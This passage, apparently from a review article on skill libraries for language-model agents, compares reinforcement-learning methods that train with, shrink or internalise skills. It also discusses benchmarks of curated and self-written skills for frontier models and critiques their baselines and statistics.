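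At test time, Skill-V also uses a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to read each task and reject retrieved skills that don't apply. Without this filter the system scored 89.1 percent, and when it relied on similarity alone it scored 71.9. On WebShop, the full system completed 85.9 percent of purchases. Ma and colleagues use the same published GRPO scores as Xia and colleagues, 77.6 and 66.1 percent, so their comparisons have the same problem of unequal starting points.

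### An agent that edits its own library

Yang, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLMASTER*, let the agent maintain the library instead of an external teacher. After each task, SkillMaster's agent reviews the attempt and either adds a skill, changes one or leaves the library alone. During training, the system tests each proposed change on four related tasks, with one attempt using the old library and one using the new. A failed attempt gets 0. A successful one gets 1 plus the share of the step limit it left unused, so solving a task in 20 of 50 steps gives 1.6. The reward for the change is

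R = average change in score + 0.3 × (tasks improved − tasks worsened) / 4

plus a small adjustment for using the right format. Suppose one task goes from failure to a 20-step success, another speeds up from 25 to 20 steps, the third fails both times and the fourth slows down from 15 to 25 steps. The changes in score are 1.6, 0.1, 0 and −0.2, which average 0.375. Two tasks improved and one worsened, so the second term adds 0.075, for a total of 0.45. The system keeps a change whenever this total is above zero.

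Each task is attempted only once with each library, so the result can be due to luck. A change that makes no difference is as likely to look helpful as harmful, so up to half of such changes could enter the library. Each proposal also takes eight extra rollouts, which plain GRPO doesn't use.

SkillMaster completed 98.7 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 82.0 percent of WebShop purchases with Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three runs. Claude wrote the agent's cold-start examples, and Yang and colleagues adapted its first library from SkillRL's, which o3 had written, so these results don't show that the agent could do without a teacher. The agent also keeps editing its library during testing, after seeing each task's outcome, so a lesson from one test task can help with a later one. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, froze the library during their tests.

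### Giving the library to an untrained model

A library can also help a model that never trained with it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VISKILL* with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images and text. Each skill is a picture card that shows a successful attempt step by step, with a short description of the strategy. The main tests were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes.

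The untrained model solved 14 percent of tasks in both Sokoban and FrozenLake. With a library that a trained agent had built, it solved 41 percent in Sokoban and 39 percent in FrozenLake. With a library it had collected itself, it solved only 29 and 33 percent. Training therefore produced better skills as well as a better policy, although the system also used a puzzle solver to reject solutions longer than necessary.

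The agent trained with ViSkill solved 82 and 84 percent. The library alone raised the untrained model's scores by 27 and 25 points, between a third and two fifths of the trained agent's improvement over that model. But it didn't necessarily supply the same share of the trained agent's success. VAGEN, a reinforcement learning method without a library, brought the same model to 79 and 74 percent, only 3 and 10 points below ViSkill. Li and colleagues matched the model and the length of training, but the methods also used different rewards, so even ViSkill's lead over VAGEN may not be entirely due to the library.

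## Training with skills and then removing them

In skill internalization, an agent trains with skills in its prompt so that it can later work without them. The skills are meant to help the agent succeed at tasks it would rarely complete alone, and reinforcement learning then stores the successful behaviour in the weights. In the best-controlled comparison, training with temporary skills raised the agent's success rate when tested without a skill library by about 7 points on ALFWorld and 5 on WebShop.

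Training with skills in the prompt can leave the agent dependent on them, because each update makes an action more likely given the prompt in which the agent took it. If every prompt contains advice to heat the apple, the agent may learn to follow the advice and still forget to use the microwave when the advice is missing. Skill-V's policy, for example, scored 16.7 points lower without its library. Internalization methods differ mainly in how they address this dependence.

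### SKILL0 shrinks the library

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, took the skills from SkillRL's library and sorted them into files, six for ALFWorld and five for question answering with a search engine. Training has three stages. With N files and K stages, stage s allows at most

N × (K − s) / (K − 1)

files in the prompt, rounded up. ALFWorld's limits are therefore 6, 3 and 0. Each file has its own set of validation tasks, and every ten training steps the system measures how much better the agent does on them with skills than without. It drops files that don't help and keeps the most helpful of the rest, up to the limit.

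SKILL0 also turns the skills and the task history into an image, which a vision-language model can read using fewer tokens. AgentOCR, a reinforcement learning method without skills, does the same with the history, so it is the fairest baseline. The table shows success rates in percent and tokens per step for a 3B model.

| Method | Skills at test time | ALFWorld | Tokens | Search questions | Tokens |
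|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | 79.9 | 1,020 | 36.4 | 610 |
| AgentOCR | No | 78.2 | 380 | 34.2 | 260 |
| SkillRL | Yes | 82.4 | 2,210 | 38.9 | 870 |
| SKILL0 | No | 87.9 | 380 | 40.8 | 180 |

On ALFWorld, SKILL0 beats AgentOCR by 9.7 points while using the same number of tokens, so its token savings over GRPO come from the images. WebShop better measures the savings from removing the skills. There, the trained 3B agent used 940 tokens per step with skills and 490 without, and it completed slightly more purchases without them (66.4 percent versus 64.1).

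SKILL0's lead over SkillRL in the table is less informative because Lu and colleagues ran SkillRL without its cold start or library updates. With a 7B model, SKILL0 scored 89.8 percent on ALFWorld, almost the same as SkillRL's published 89.9.

The search result depends on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. SKILL0 answered 63.7 percent of them and GRPO 26.4 percent. Averaged over the other six benchmarks, GRPO leads by 1.1 points with the 3B model and by 2.1 points with the 7B model.

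Withdrawing the skills gradually seems to matter. When the limit stayed at six skill files throughout training, ALFWorld success fell by 13.3 points once the skills were removed, whereas it rose by 1.6 points when the limit had shrunk over time. The choice of files also mattered, since an agent trained with randomly chosen ones reached only 62.9 percent without skills.

### More credit for unaided success

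While SKILL0's prompts still contain skills, every attempt at a task includes them, so a success doesn't show whether the agent needed them. In *SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), the agent makes some attempts with a skill and some without it in the same group.

Mixing the attempts creates a new problem, because GRPO then gives an unaided success the same advantage as an aided one, although the agent will need to succeed unaided after training. Suppose that all four attempts with a skill succeed, and one of four without it succeeds. Across all eight, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so every success gets (1 − 0.625)/0.484, or +0.77. If the unaided attempts were normalized separately, their mean would be 0.25 and their standard deviation 0.433, so the unaided success would get (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73.

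SkillC combines the two calculations:

A = A_joint + 0.4 × (A_own ± C)

A_joint compares an attempt with all the others, and A_own compares it only with attempts under the same condition. The correction C is positive for unaided attempts and negative for aided ones. It grows with the difference in success rate between the two conditions and is zero when the skill doesn't help. In the example the difference is 0.75. If we use that as C, leaving out SkillC's smoothing and scaling, and treat the eight attempts as the whole batch, the advantages are:

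| Attempt | Joint | Own condition | SkillC |
|---|---|---|---|
| With skill, success | +0.77 | 0 | +0.47 |
| Without skill, success | +0.77 | +1.73 | +1.77 |
| Without skill, failure | −1.29 | −0.58 | −1.22 |

The success without skills now counts almost four times as much as one with skills. As the agent learns to succeed without skills, the correction shrinks, and SkillC makes fewer attempts with skills and retires the skills that no longer help.

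With Qwen2.5-7B, SkillC completed 90.6 percent of ALFWorld tasks without skills, compared with 85.9 percent for SKILL0. When Lin and colleagues normalized all attempts together, SkillC completed 88.4 percent, so separate normalization added 2.2 points, or about three tasks in 140. SkillC solved 88.9 percent of tasks with two objects, compared with SKILL0's 55.5 percent, but SKILL0 solved all of the simplest tasks and SkillC solved only 88.5 percent of them. Lin and colleagues suspect that when an agent already does well, the difference between conditions is too small to guide training and SkillC may retire skills too early. Each training step took 20 to 26 percent longer with SkillC than with GRPO.

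GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't use skills, did just as well, with a published ALFWorld score of 90.8 percent. Unlike GRPO, it also compares actions that different attempts took from the same situation to identify which steps in a long attempt were useful. Crediting individual steps more accurately can apparently improve on GRPO as much as temporary skills do, and a developer could use both.

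### Copying actions into the plain prompt

*SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) first trains the agent with GiGPO for 30 to 50 steps, until it has enough successes to learn from. A frozen copy of the agent then summarises the agent's own unaided successes as skills, so SIRI needs neither a stronger model nor a ready-made library. One ALFWorld skill is to go to the next most likely storage place when an object isn't in the first place the agent looked.

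SIRI tests whether these skills help by including the retrieved skills in only half of the attempts at each task. It makes a skill active if it keeps raising the reward and removes it from the library if it keeps lowering the reward.

In the last phase, the model learns to take the same actions without skills in its prompt that it took with them, a form of distillation in which the model is its own teacher. SIRI trains the model on these actions but not on its written reasoning. It uses an action only if attempts at that task with skills earned a higher average reward than attempts without them, and the action itself has a positive advantage. Actions with larger advantages get more weight. For example, if three of four attempts with skills succeed and one of four without them does, SIRI uses the positive-advantage actions from the attempts with skills. If the numbers are reversed, it uses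 none.

The WebShop results show why this last phase may be necessary:

| Agent | Skills at test time | Successful purchases (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | No | 72.8 |
| SIRI before distillation | Yes | 80.5 |
| SIRI before distillation | No | 71.9 |
| SIRI after distillation | No | 81.3 |

Before distillation, training with skills had raised the agent's score only while it could read them, and without them it did no better than GiGPO. After distillation, it scored about as well without skills as it previously had with them. SIRI also continued ordinary reinforcement learning during distillation, which may explain some of the gain. The result comes from one training run, and SIRI's scores correspond to 103, 92 and 104 purchases out of 128.

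On ALFWorld, SIRI scored 93.0 percent, 2.2 points more than GiGPO. On WebShop, SIRI's agent improved faster at first when Gemini-3-Flash wrote the skills, but the version that wrote its own skills had nearly caught up by the end. A strong teacher may therefore matter less when the agent can already succeed often enough to supply good examples.

### Skills for acting and skills for learning

The skill that helps an agent most on its current task may not be the best one to train with. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *PATS* that GRPO learns from groups that contain both successes and failures. If a skill raises the agent's success rate from 50 to 90 percent, the chance that a group of eight attempts is mixed falls from 99 to 57 percent.

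PATS starts reinforcement learning with an empty library. After each training step, a frozen Qwen2.5-7B model reads summaries of the latest attempts and edits the library. It adds skills for task types where the agent's success rate is below 30 percent, mostly rewrites them where the rate is between 30 and 85 percent, and trims them where the rate is higher. In one run, it added the skill "Heat the object before placing it in a receptacle" at step 19. It later changed this to "Before placing an object, ensure it is heated properly", and had removed it by step 150.

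To compare the two uses of skills, Shi and colleagues took five checkpoints from the training of a 1.5B model. Each checkpoint attempted about 30 ALFWorld tasks under three conditions: with no skills, with a fixed library of 55 skills like SkillRL's, and with PATS's current library. It attempted each task eight times per condition. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the reward within each group of eight attempts, averaged over groups.

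| Training step | Success, no skills | Success, fixed library | Success, PATS | Spread, no skills | Spread, fixed library | Spread, PATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 | 10.2 | 7.0 | 0.089 | 0.135 | 0.087 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 15.2 | 5.1 | 0.134 | 0.176 | 0.086 |
| 20 | 36.3 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 0.251 | 0.313 | 0.302 |
| 30 | 59.4 | 62.9 | 58.2 | 0.316 | 0.313 | 0.300 |
| 40 | 59.6 | 61.7 | 62.9 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.199 |

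The fixed library helped the agent act at every checkpoint, but helped less as the agent improved. Shi and colleagues illustrate its disadvantage with a task in which the agent has to clean a potato and put it in the fridge. Out of eight attempts in each condition, the agent succeeded once without skills, seven times with the fixed library, and four times with PATS's library, which gave the largest possible spread of outcomes.

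The averages don't support this explanation. The fixed library produced a larger spread than PATS's library at all five checkpoints, so by this measure the fixed library should have been better for learning.

Over a whole training run, however, agents that started with the 55 imported skills did worse. They reached 70.2 ± 7.7 percent without skills at the end, compared with 80.7 ± 1.5 percent for agents that started with an empty library. The imported library had room for 80 entries and filled up by step 10, while PATS's standard library could hold only 30. The difference could therefore be due to clutter just as easily as to too much help.

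### What temporary skills add

Shi and colleagues also trained agents with GRPO, SKILL0 and SkillRL themselves, running each method three times. They tested all agents on the same 140 ALFWorld tasks and 500 WebShop tasks. The table shows success rates in percent and, for the 7B model, tokens per ALFWorld task.

| Method | Skills at test time | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B | Tokens |
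|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | 67.9 ± 3.5 | 71.7 ± 3.0 | 57.6 ± 10.3 | 17,060 |
| SKILL0 | No | 57.6 ± 3.2 | 78.1 ± 5.0 | 63.3 ± 0.7 | 14,162 |
| SkillRL | Yes | 71.9 ± 2.6 | 91.4 ± 2.1 | 72.1 ± 1.8 | 29,933 |
| SkillRL | No | 47.4 ± 9.4 | 84.8 ± 1.2 | 70.1 ± 5.3 | 11,908 |
| PATS | Yes | 79.0 ± 0.3 | 90.0 ± 2.3 | 78.2 ± 0.2 | 11,774 |
| PATS | No | 80.7 ± 1.5 | 89.3 ± 1.0 | 78.4 ± 0.2 | 10,455 |

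PATS loses almost nothing when its library is removed, while SkillRL loses 6.7 points on ALFWorld with the 7B model and 24.5 with the 1.5B model. SKILL0 does worse than GRPO with the smaller model, perhaps because that model uses skills poorly before it has had any practice. In Shi and colleagues' run with the 7B model, SKILL0 scored 37.6 percent on Bamboogle, compared with the 66.9 percent Lu and colleagues had reported.

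PATS's large lead over GRPO again includes the effect of a cold start. PATS and SkillRL both began with fine-tuning on examples that contain skills, while the GRPO baseline had no such fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues also trained an agent with the same fine-tuning followed by GRPO without skills, a comparison missing from the original SkillRL experiments. This agent reached 73.6 percent on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model and 73.7 percent on WebShop with the 7B model.

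On ALFWorld, the fine-tuning accounts for 5.7 points of PATS's 12.9-point lead and the temporary skills for 7.1. On WebShop, the fine-tuning accounts for 16.1 points of the 20.8 and the skills for 4.7. Both gains from the skills are several times the spread between runs without skills. They may be slightly overestimated, because the agent without skills had learned from examples written for an agent with skills.

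The fine-tuning was essential to PATS with the small model. Without it, PATS reached only 47.9 percent on ALFWorld, 20 points below plain GRPO.

### The case for keeping some skills outside

In *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that an empty library is the wrong goal. A model has limited capacity, so storing a narrow, rarely needed procedure in the weights may not be worth the training. But keeping every skill in the library makes prompts longer and the right skill harder to retrieve.

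Their system, SLIM, lets the library grow or shrink. Every ten training steps, it examines up to four of the most frequently used skills. For each one, it finds the validation tasks that use the skill and calculates

value = success rate with the current library − success rate without that skill

SLIM averages this value over successive tests. It keeps a skill whose value is clearly positive and retires one whose value stays near or below zero after enough use. If the agent keeps failing at tasks that use a low-value skill, o3 writes a new skill based on those failures.

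SLIM, like TrackRL, can underestimate the value of skills that duplicate each other. It reduces this risk by measuring again after every removal, so once the first duplicate is gone, the new estimate can show the value of the second.

Shen and colleagues compared SLIM with two extremes: SkillRL, whose skill library grows, and SKILL0, whose library disappears. On ALFWorld and search questions, SLIM with Qwen3-4B beat the best other method by an average of 7.1 points. SLIM ended with a small library on ALFWorld and WebShop and almost none on search questions.

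The comparison supports letting the size of the library depend on the task, but it doesn't show that the model had run out of capacity. A few dozen short skills are very little text for a model with four billion weights. SLIM also measures a skill's value for an agent that has been training with that skill in its prompt. SIRI's agent depended on its skills when trained this way, but stopped depending on them after distillation. With a different kind of training, the model may have been able to learn some of the skills SLIM kept into its weights.

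The argument is stronger for rare tasks. If a procedure comes up once in 10,000 requests, the agent gets few attempts to learn it, while a written skill is available from the first request. ALFWorld is a poor test of this because it has only six types of task and repeats all of them throughout training.

### Gains and losses from removing the library

The main gain from removing the skills is a shorter prompt. With the 7B model, PATS without skills used about a third as many tokens per ALFWorld task as SkillRL with its library, and its success rate was only 2.1 points lower, roughly the spread between runs. The agent also needs no retriever, so it can't receive the wrong skill. These benefits apply to every task, whereas training happens only once and took about 180 GPU-hours for one PATS run with the 1.5B model.

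In exchange, the developer can no longer correct the agent by editing its skills, which is how SCALAR adapted to changed recipes in Craftax. If a recipe changes after training, the agent needs either more training or a new skill in its prompt that contradicts what it learned. How reliably it would follow such a skill is an open question.

Skills trained into one model's weights also can't be transferred to another model the way a written library can. GPT-5.6 Sol could use Claude Opus 5's skill library for robot tasks, but anyone who trains skills into the weights has to repeat the training when they adopt a new base model. The old library can help with that if the developer has kept it, although it is no longer a readable record of what the trained agent does.

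## Written skills for frontier models

Users of frontier models, the most capable models available, usually can't change the weights but can give the models written skills. In the largest test so far, skills checked by people raised the success rate by an average of 16.6 points. Skills that the models wrote for themselves helped in some set-ups and hurt in others. None of these tests includes a comparison group trained without skills. The developers had already trained the models with reinforcement learning, so the tests measure what a skill library adds to that training, not whether it could replace the training.

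### The Agent Skills format

Anthropic introduced the Agent Skills format in October 2025, and coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex now support it. A skill is a folder that contains a file called SKILL.md. The file begins with a name and a one-line description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. A small skill for estimating flood risk might look like this (an invented example):

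```
flood-frequency/
  SKILL.md
  scripts/fit_peaks.py
  references/data_format.md
```

```
---
name: flood-frequency
description: Estimate how often a river floods from streamflow records.
---
1. Take the highest flow of each year.
2. Fit a Log-Pearson Type III distribution with scripts/fit_peaks.py.
3. If the station's file has gaps, read references/data_format.md.
```

The agent loads the skill in stages. At first, its prompt contains only the name and description. If these fit the task, the agent opens the instructions, and it runs the script or reads the reference document only when it needs to. This saves space in the prompt. Half of all public skills have instructions longer than about 1,200 tokens, so 100 skills of that length would take up 120,000 tokens. Their descriptions would take up only 5,000 if each were 50 tokens long. But if the agent can't tell from the description that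 a skill fits the task, it will never see the rest of the skill.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills, up from 37,000 in January 2026, though the same skill can appear in more than one of its sources. About 60 percent of the folders that could be downloaded contained only SKILL.md. Public skills scored an average of 6.2 out of 12 for quality, compared with 10.1 for the skills in the benchmark, so the benchmark results come from much better skills than a user would typically find.

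### What curated skills add

SkillsBench has 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Most would take a human specialist one to four hours. Each task comes with curated skills, and a program checks the agent's final output. The skills may explain how to solve a kind of problem but must not contain the task's answer, and the instructions never specify which skill to use.

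Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that connects the model to files and tools. Each combination attempted every task three times without skills and three times with them. The average success rate rose from 33.9 percent without skills to 50.5 percent with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

The largest gains came from specialist knowledge that the models hadn't applied on their own. One task was to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents improvised with simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution, and succeeded in 1.9 percent of attempts. The curated skill specified the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and the functions that fit it, and success rose to 68.5 percent. Natural science gained 28.8 points, while software engineering gained 11.6 and mathematics and operations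 research 9.7. Models probably learn more about programming and mathematics in training, which leaves less for a skill to add.

The average gain would be smaller on an ordinary mix of tasks, because SkillsBench's reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The tests also lack a control in which the agent gets an equally long text without useful procedures, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

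Skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four attempts out of 54, which could easily be due to chance. When Li and colleagues read some of these attempts, they found skills that led the agent to use a needlessly complicated method or replaced a simpler one that would have worked.

They also recommend short, focused skills. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, and tasks with four or more gained 10.1. Tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7. But these comparisons are between different tasks, and only five tasks are in the longest-documentation group. A harder task may need more documentation and still be harder to solve. A direct test would give agents a short and a long version of the same skill.

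### Skills written before the first attempt

Li and colleagues also tested self-generated skills with three of the combinations. One agent, which had a skill from Anthropic on how to write skills, read the task and its files and wrote new skills without solving the task. A second agent, which couldn't see the first one's reasoning, then attempted the task with those skills. The table gives success rates in percent.

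| Harness and model | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Curated skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while self-generated skills lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5. Claude Code ran at its "max" effort setting with self-generated skills but at "high" without skills. More effort should normally help, so this probably doesn't explain the drop. The other two agents used the same setting in both conditions. A few runs with self-generated skills are missing, but even if all eight missing runs with Gemini had succeeded, its score would have risen by only about three points.

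To find out what went wrong, Li and colleagues read a few attempts with unusually large differences between conditions. Some self-generated skills contained errors stated with confidence. In a task about the mass of a scanned object, the skill stated that the coordinates were in millimetres and converted them. In both attempts, the agent ran the skill's script without questioning it and got a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. However, the benchmark's designers later changed the test to accept the millimetre interpretation too, so the failure was partly due to how they had set the task.

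With Claude Code, one agent wrote the skills and a second was meant to solve the task in the same working environment, but writing the skills sometimes took up the whole run. In one case, the first agent produced and checked a correct file but saved it in a temporary folder because its instructions said not to solve the task. The run ended before the second agent produced anything.

In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini CLI attempts examined, the agent never mentioned the skills. A skill can't mislead an agent that hasn't read it, so if most attempts were like these, something other than bad advice must explain much of the 11-point drop. This weakens the result as evidence about the quality of self-generated skills. The result does show that asking a model to write skills before it has tried a task, and then leaving another agent to find them, works badly.

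### Skills written after a success

Self-written skills did better when an agent wrote them after solving the task. In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four agents, all using GPT-5.5, on 75 of the SkillsBench tasks. Their own agent, MUSE-Autoskill, creates skills and attaches notes to each one about how it has worked in use. If a skill contains code and the agent has written tests for it, the agent runs those tests.

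In the main experiment, the agent first attempted each task without skills. If the attempt was usable, the agent turned it into a skill, then tried the same task five more times with that skill available. The table gives MUSE-Autoskill's average scores in percent. In the self-created condition, tasks for which the agent had not created a skill counted as zero. The last row is derived from the other two.

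| Tasks | No skills | Self-created skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 47.0 | 53.4 | 59.7 |
| 47 with a self-created skill | 74.9 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| 28 without one | 0 | 0 | 23.6 |

Self-created skills raised the overall score by 6.5 points, about half the gain from human-written skills. The whole gap comes from the 28 tasks that the agent never solved alone. It had no success to learn from on those tasks, so its own skills couldn't supply the knowledge it lacked, while human-written skills let it succeed nearly a quarter of the time. The agent could already solve the other 47 tasks sometimes. Its own skills made it more reliable on them and worked better than the human-written ones.

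The score on those 47 tasks probably overstates what the agent learned, because Lin and colleagues tested each skill on the task that had produced it. They inspected the skills and found no stored answers, but some contained file names, folder paths or ranges of numbers from the original attempt. These details help when the agent repeats the task but may not help with a different one. They can also fail on the same task, as when a skill for controlling a simulated heating system relied on a calibration that had worked once and the agent's score fell from 80 to 20 percent.

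A second benchmark, SkillLearnBench, has 20 tasks with several versions of each. MUSE-Autoskill solved 43 of 100 versions without skills, 48 with its own skills and 72 with human-written ones. It tried each version only once, so the five extra successes are weak evidence that its own skills help, but the advantage of human-written skills is large.

Both studies tested Codex with GPT-5.5. Its score fell 11.3 points with skills written before an attempt and rose 2.7 points with skills written afterwards. Writing skills after an attempt gave the agent evidence that the method worked, and that procedure kept only skills from usable attempts. The two studies used nearly the same tasks, so these differences in procedure are a likely explanation for the opposite results.

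MUSE-Autoskill's skills also worked in another agent harness, Hermes, which scored 59.0 percent on the 47 tasks without skills, 64.3 percent with human-written skills and 82.8 percent with MUSE-Autoskill's. The skills' usefulness therefore didn't depend on the agent that wrote them. But Hermes used the same model on the same tasks, so this doesn't show that the skills would work for a different model.

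Creating a skill took a median of 364,000 tokens. MUSE-Autoskill used about 499,000 tokens per attempt with its own skills and 579,000 without any, so after about five attempts a skill has saved as many tokens as it took to create. This is reasonable for a job that recurs every week, but the calculation assumes that later jobs are as similar as repeated attempts at one task.

### A library or the history itself

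An agent that works through a series of tasks could simply keep the history of its earlier work and the feedback it received. *ContinualSkillBench* tests whether writing skills adds anything to that history. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields roughly from easy to hard, with later tasks likely to need some of the same abilities as earlier ones. Two of their models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7, worked through the law, finance and healthcare tasks under three conditions:

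- Independent: the agent starts every task with no history and no library.
- In-context: the agent keeps its history and feedback but can't create or change skills.
- Skill-maintaining: the agent keeps the same history and feedback, and after each task it can also add or revise skills.

On tasks with valid outputs in all the conditions compared, the average scores were 0.469, 0.585 and 0.582 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all tasks, they were 0.465, 0.569 and 0.568. Working through the tasks in order helped a good deal, but maintaining skills added nothing on average. Without the in-context condition for comparison, the skill library would have appeared to raise the average score by 0.113.

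Some of the improvement may have come from learning what kind of answer the test required. On healthcare questions that required an exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 0.321 in the independent condition to 0.857 in the in-context condition, and it got the same score when it also maintained skills. Learning the right format could explain this increase as easily as learning about medicine could.

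The average combines two types of task that had different results. On questions with an exact answer, skill maintenance did better in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. On open-ended tasks, which a language model graded against a list of criteria, keeping only the history did better in five of six. Guan and colleagues suggest that written skills help an agent repeat a fixed procedure but tie it too closely to old solutions when a task is open-ended. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In four of the five comparisons that favoured skills on exact answers, the scores correspond to a lead of one question.

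The experiment also didn't test a library when the agent lacks the full history, which is when a library should be most useful. The skill-maintaining agent had that history, so it rarely needed a skill to remember anything. An agent starting a new session, or a different agent taking over the work, would have the skills but not the history. A better test of whether skills are worth keeping would compare a short library against no history, or a library against a history that no longer fits in the prompt.

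### Which models benefit

In SkillsBench, models in the middle of the range gained most from skills. The nine combinations that solved between 25 and 40 percent of tasks without skills gained an average of 19.9 points. The three weaker combinations gained 13.2 points, and the six stronger ones 13.4. SEAR's robot tasks showed a similar pattern. A weak model may be unable to carry out the instructions, while a strong one already has some of the knowledge they provide.

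How much skills help also depends on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points from skills in Claude Code but only 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness, although it scored almost the same in both without skills. Anthropic trained its models with the Agent Skills format in mind, which Li and colleagues suspect may give them an advantage. In OpenHands, however, all three Claude models gained less than the average.

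Skills from experts may also affect how readily a model tries something new. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, had newer models write programs for simulated robots. The five tasks included hanging a wrench on a hook and plugging in a USB-C cable. Every model had 30 general skills and expert skills written for each task. Each model wrote a program, then revised it twice after reading reports of how it had performed.

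The researchers also compared each line of the first program with the code in the skills and counted lines without an exact match as new. The table gives success rates and the share of new lines, both in percent.

| Model | First program | After two revisions | New lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, extra-high effort | 45 | 74 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 64 | 12 |
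| GPT-6 Astra | 43 | 48 | 4–7 |
| Kimi K3 | 39 | 46 | 4–7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 46 | 4–7 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 38 | 44 | 4–7 |

The three models that wrote the most new code also improved the most. Chen and colleagues conclude that weaker models are limited by expert skills, which they mostly recombine, while stronger models build on the skills and change them where they don't fit.

The first half of this conclusion goes beyond the evidence. All the models in the comparison had the expert skills, so it can't show whether any of them would have done better without them. "Weaker" also describes performance only on these tasks. GPT-6 Astra is in the weaker group, although it solved most of HExA's catapult puzzles without skills. A model that is bad at repairing robot programs might write little new code and improve slowly even if the skills didn't limit it.

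The results are also noisy. Each model wrote about five programs per task, and a program for meshing gears or inserting a plug usually works in every test scene or in none. If one such program out of 25 starts working, the overall score rises by four points. The last four models in the table gained between one and seven points, which is therefore too little to rank them.

Detailed feedback can partly replace expert skills. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5's first programs succeeded 3 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent in the table, which suggests that the agent no longer had the expert skills. After revision, its success rate was 19 percent when the feedback reports gave only the outcome, and 52 percent when they also described each step and the positions of the relevant parts. One agent had kept changing the last movement of the wrench because the failure became visible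 there. The step-by-step report showed that the agent had misjudged the position of the wrench's ring much earlier.

Feedback didn't replace all of the experts' knowledge. To drop a syringe into a disposal box, the robot has to turn it upright before reaching the narrow opening. Of 19 first programs written without expert skills, 17 carried or released the syringe flat. Feedback often led the agents to turn it above the lid, but none of them built a general model of possible collisions like the one in the human-written program.

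### Easy and hard tasks

A skill can also help more on hard tasks than on easy ones, where the agent may do well with a simple method. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ORAgentBench* on 107 operations research problems, such as planning deliveries or staff schedules. The agent receives data files and a description of the business rules, and must write a program that produces a plan. To pass, the plan must break no rules, which a hidden check verifies, and be good enough compared with a reference solution.

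The skill experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4. The base skills are four general guides to operations research, and the expert skills come from specialists in the field. The table gives pass rates in percent.

| Skills | Easy (32 tasks) | Medium (41 tasks) | Hard (34 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 39.0 | 17.6 |
| Base | 46.9 | 39.0 | 20.6 |
| Expert | 59.8 | 36.2 | 21.5 |

Expert skills lowered the pass rate by 2.7 points on easy tasks and 2.9 on medium ones, and raised it by 3.9 on hard ones. Each difference is about one task. The expert scores also don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which is odd for a single run where each task either passes or fails. Li, Cai and colleagues call the findings descriptive because they ran each condition only once.

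The share of hard tasks with a valid plan rose more clearly, from 24 to 35 percent, or about four extra tasks. The expert skills include advice to secure a valid plan before improving it, and this seems to have worked. But most of the additional plans weren't good enough to pass. In some runs, the agent followed the recommended procedure and became more confident but not more accurate.

The base skills made the largest difference in the table. The agent passed five fewer easy tasks with them. Every agent in the main ORAgentBench comparison had these skills, including GPT-5.4, which came first with 38 of 107 tasks but passed 42 without any skills.

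## Reading, checking and repairing a skill library

Reading a skill may not be enough to know whether an agent used it, what the agent will do with it, or how an edit would change the agent's behaviour, even though people often call skill libraries interpretable because they can read them. Logs usually show which skill an agent opened. Predicting what the agent will then do is much harder, because agents skip and change the steps in their skills. No study seems to have tested how well people can predict this. Editing a skill can change what an agent does, but checking an edit often takes more work than making it, because a repair for one task can break others.

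### What reading a skill leaves open

*Synapse* (2026) describes a text skill for answering questions about scanned documents. One of its rules is to return only the requested value and leave out units unless the question asks for them. Suppose a form gives a company's sales as "4.2 million dollars" and the question is "What were the sales?" The agent could answer "4.2 million" or just "4.2", because the rule doesn't define "unit". It could also ignore the rule and copy the whole phrase. To predict the answer, a reader would need to know how this particular model interprets the rule.

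The function `heat_and_store` from the apple example is more exact, but if the kitchen has two apples, the result depends on which one `find(item)` returns. So a programmer must also read the helper functions to predict what a call will do, and even then can't predict whether the model will make the call.

Code can also grow too long to read in practice. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a robotics project that ran 123 rounds of automated skill discovery. One of its skills for interpreting what the robot sees grew to 3,056 lines with 33 thresholds.

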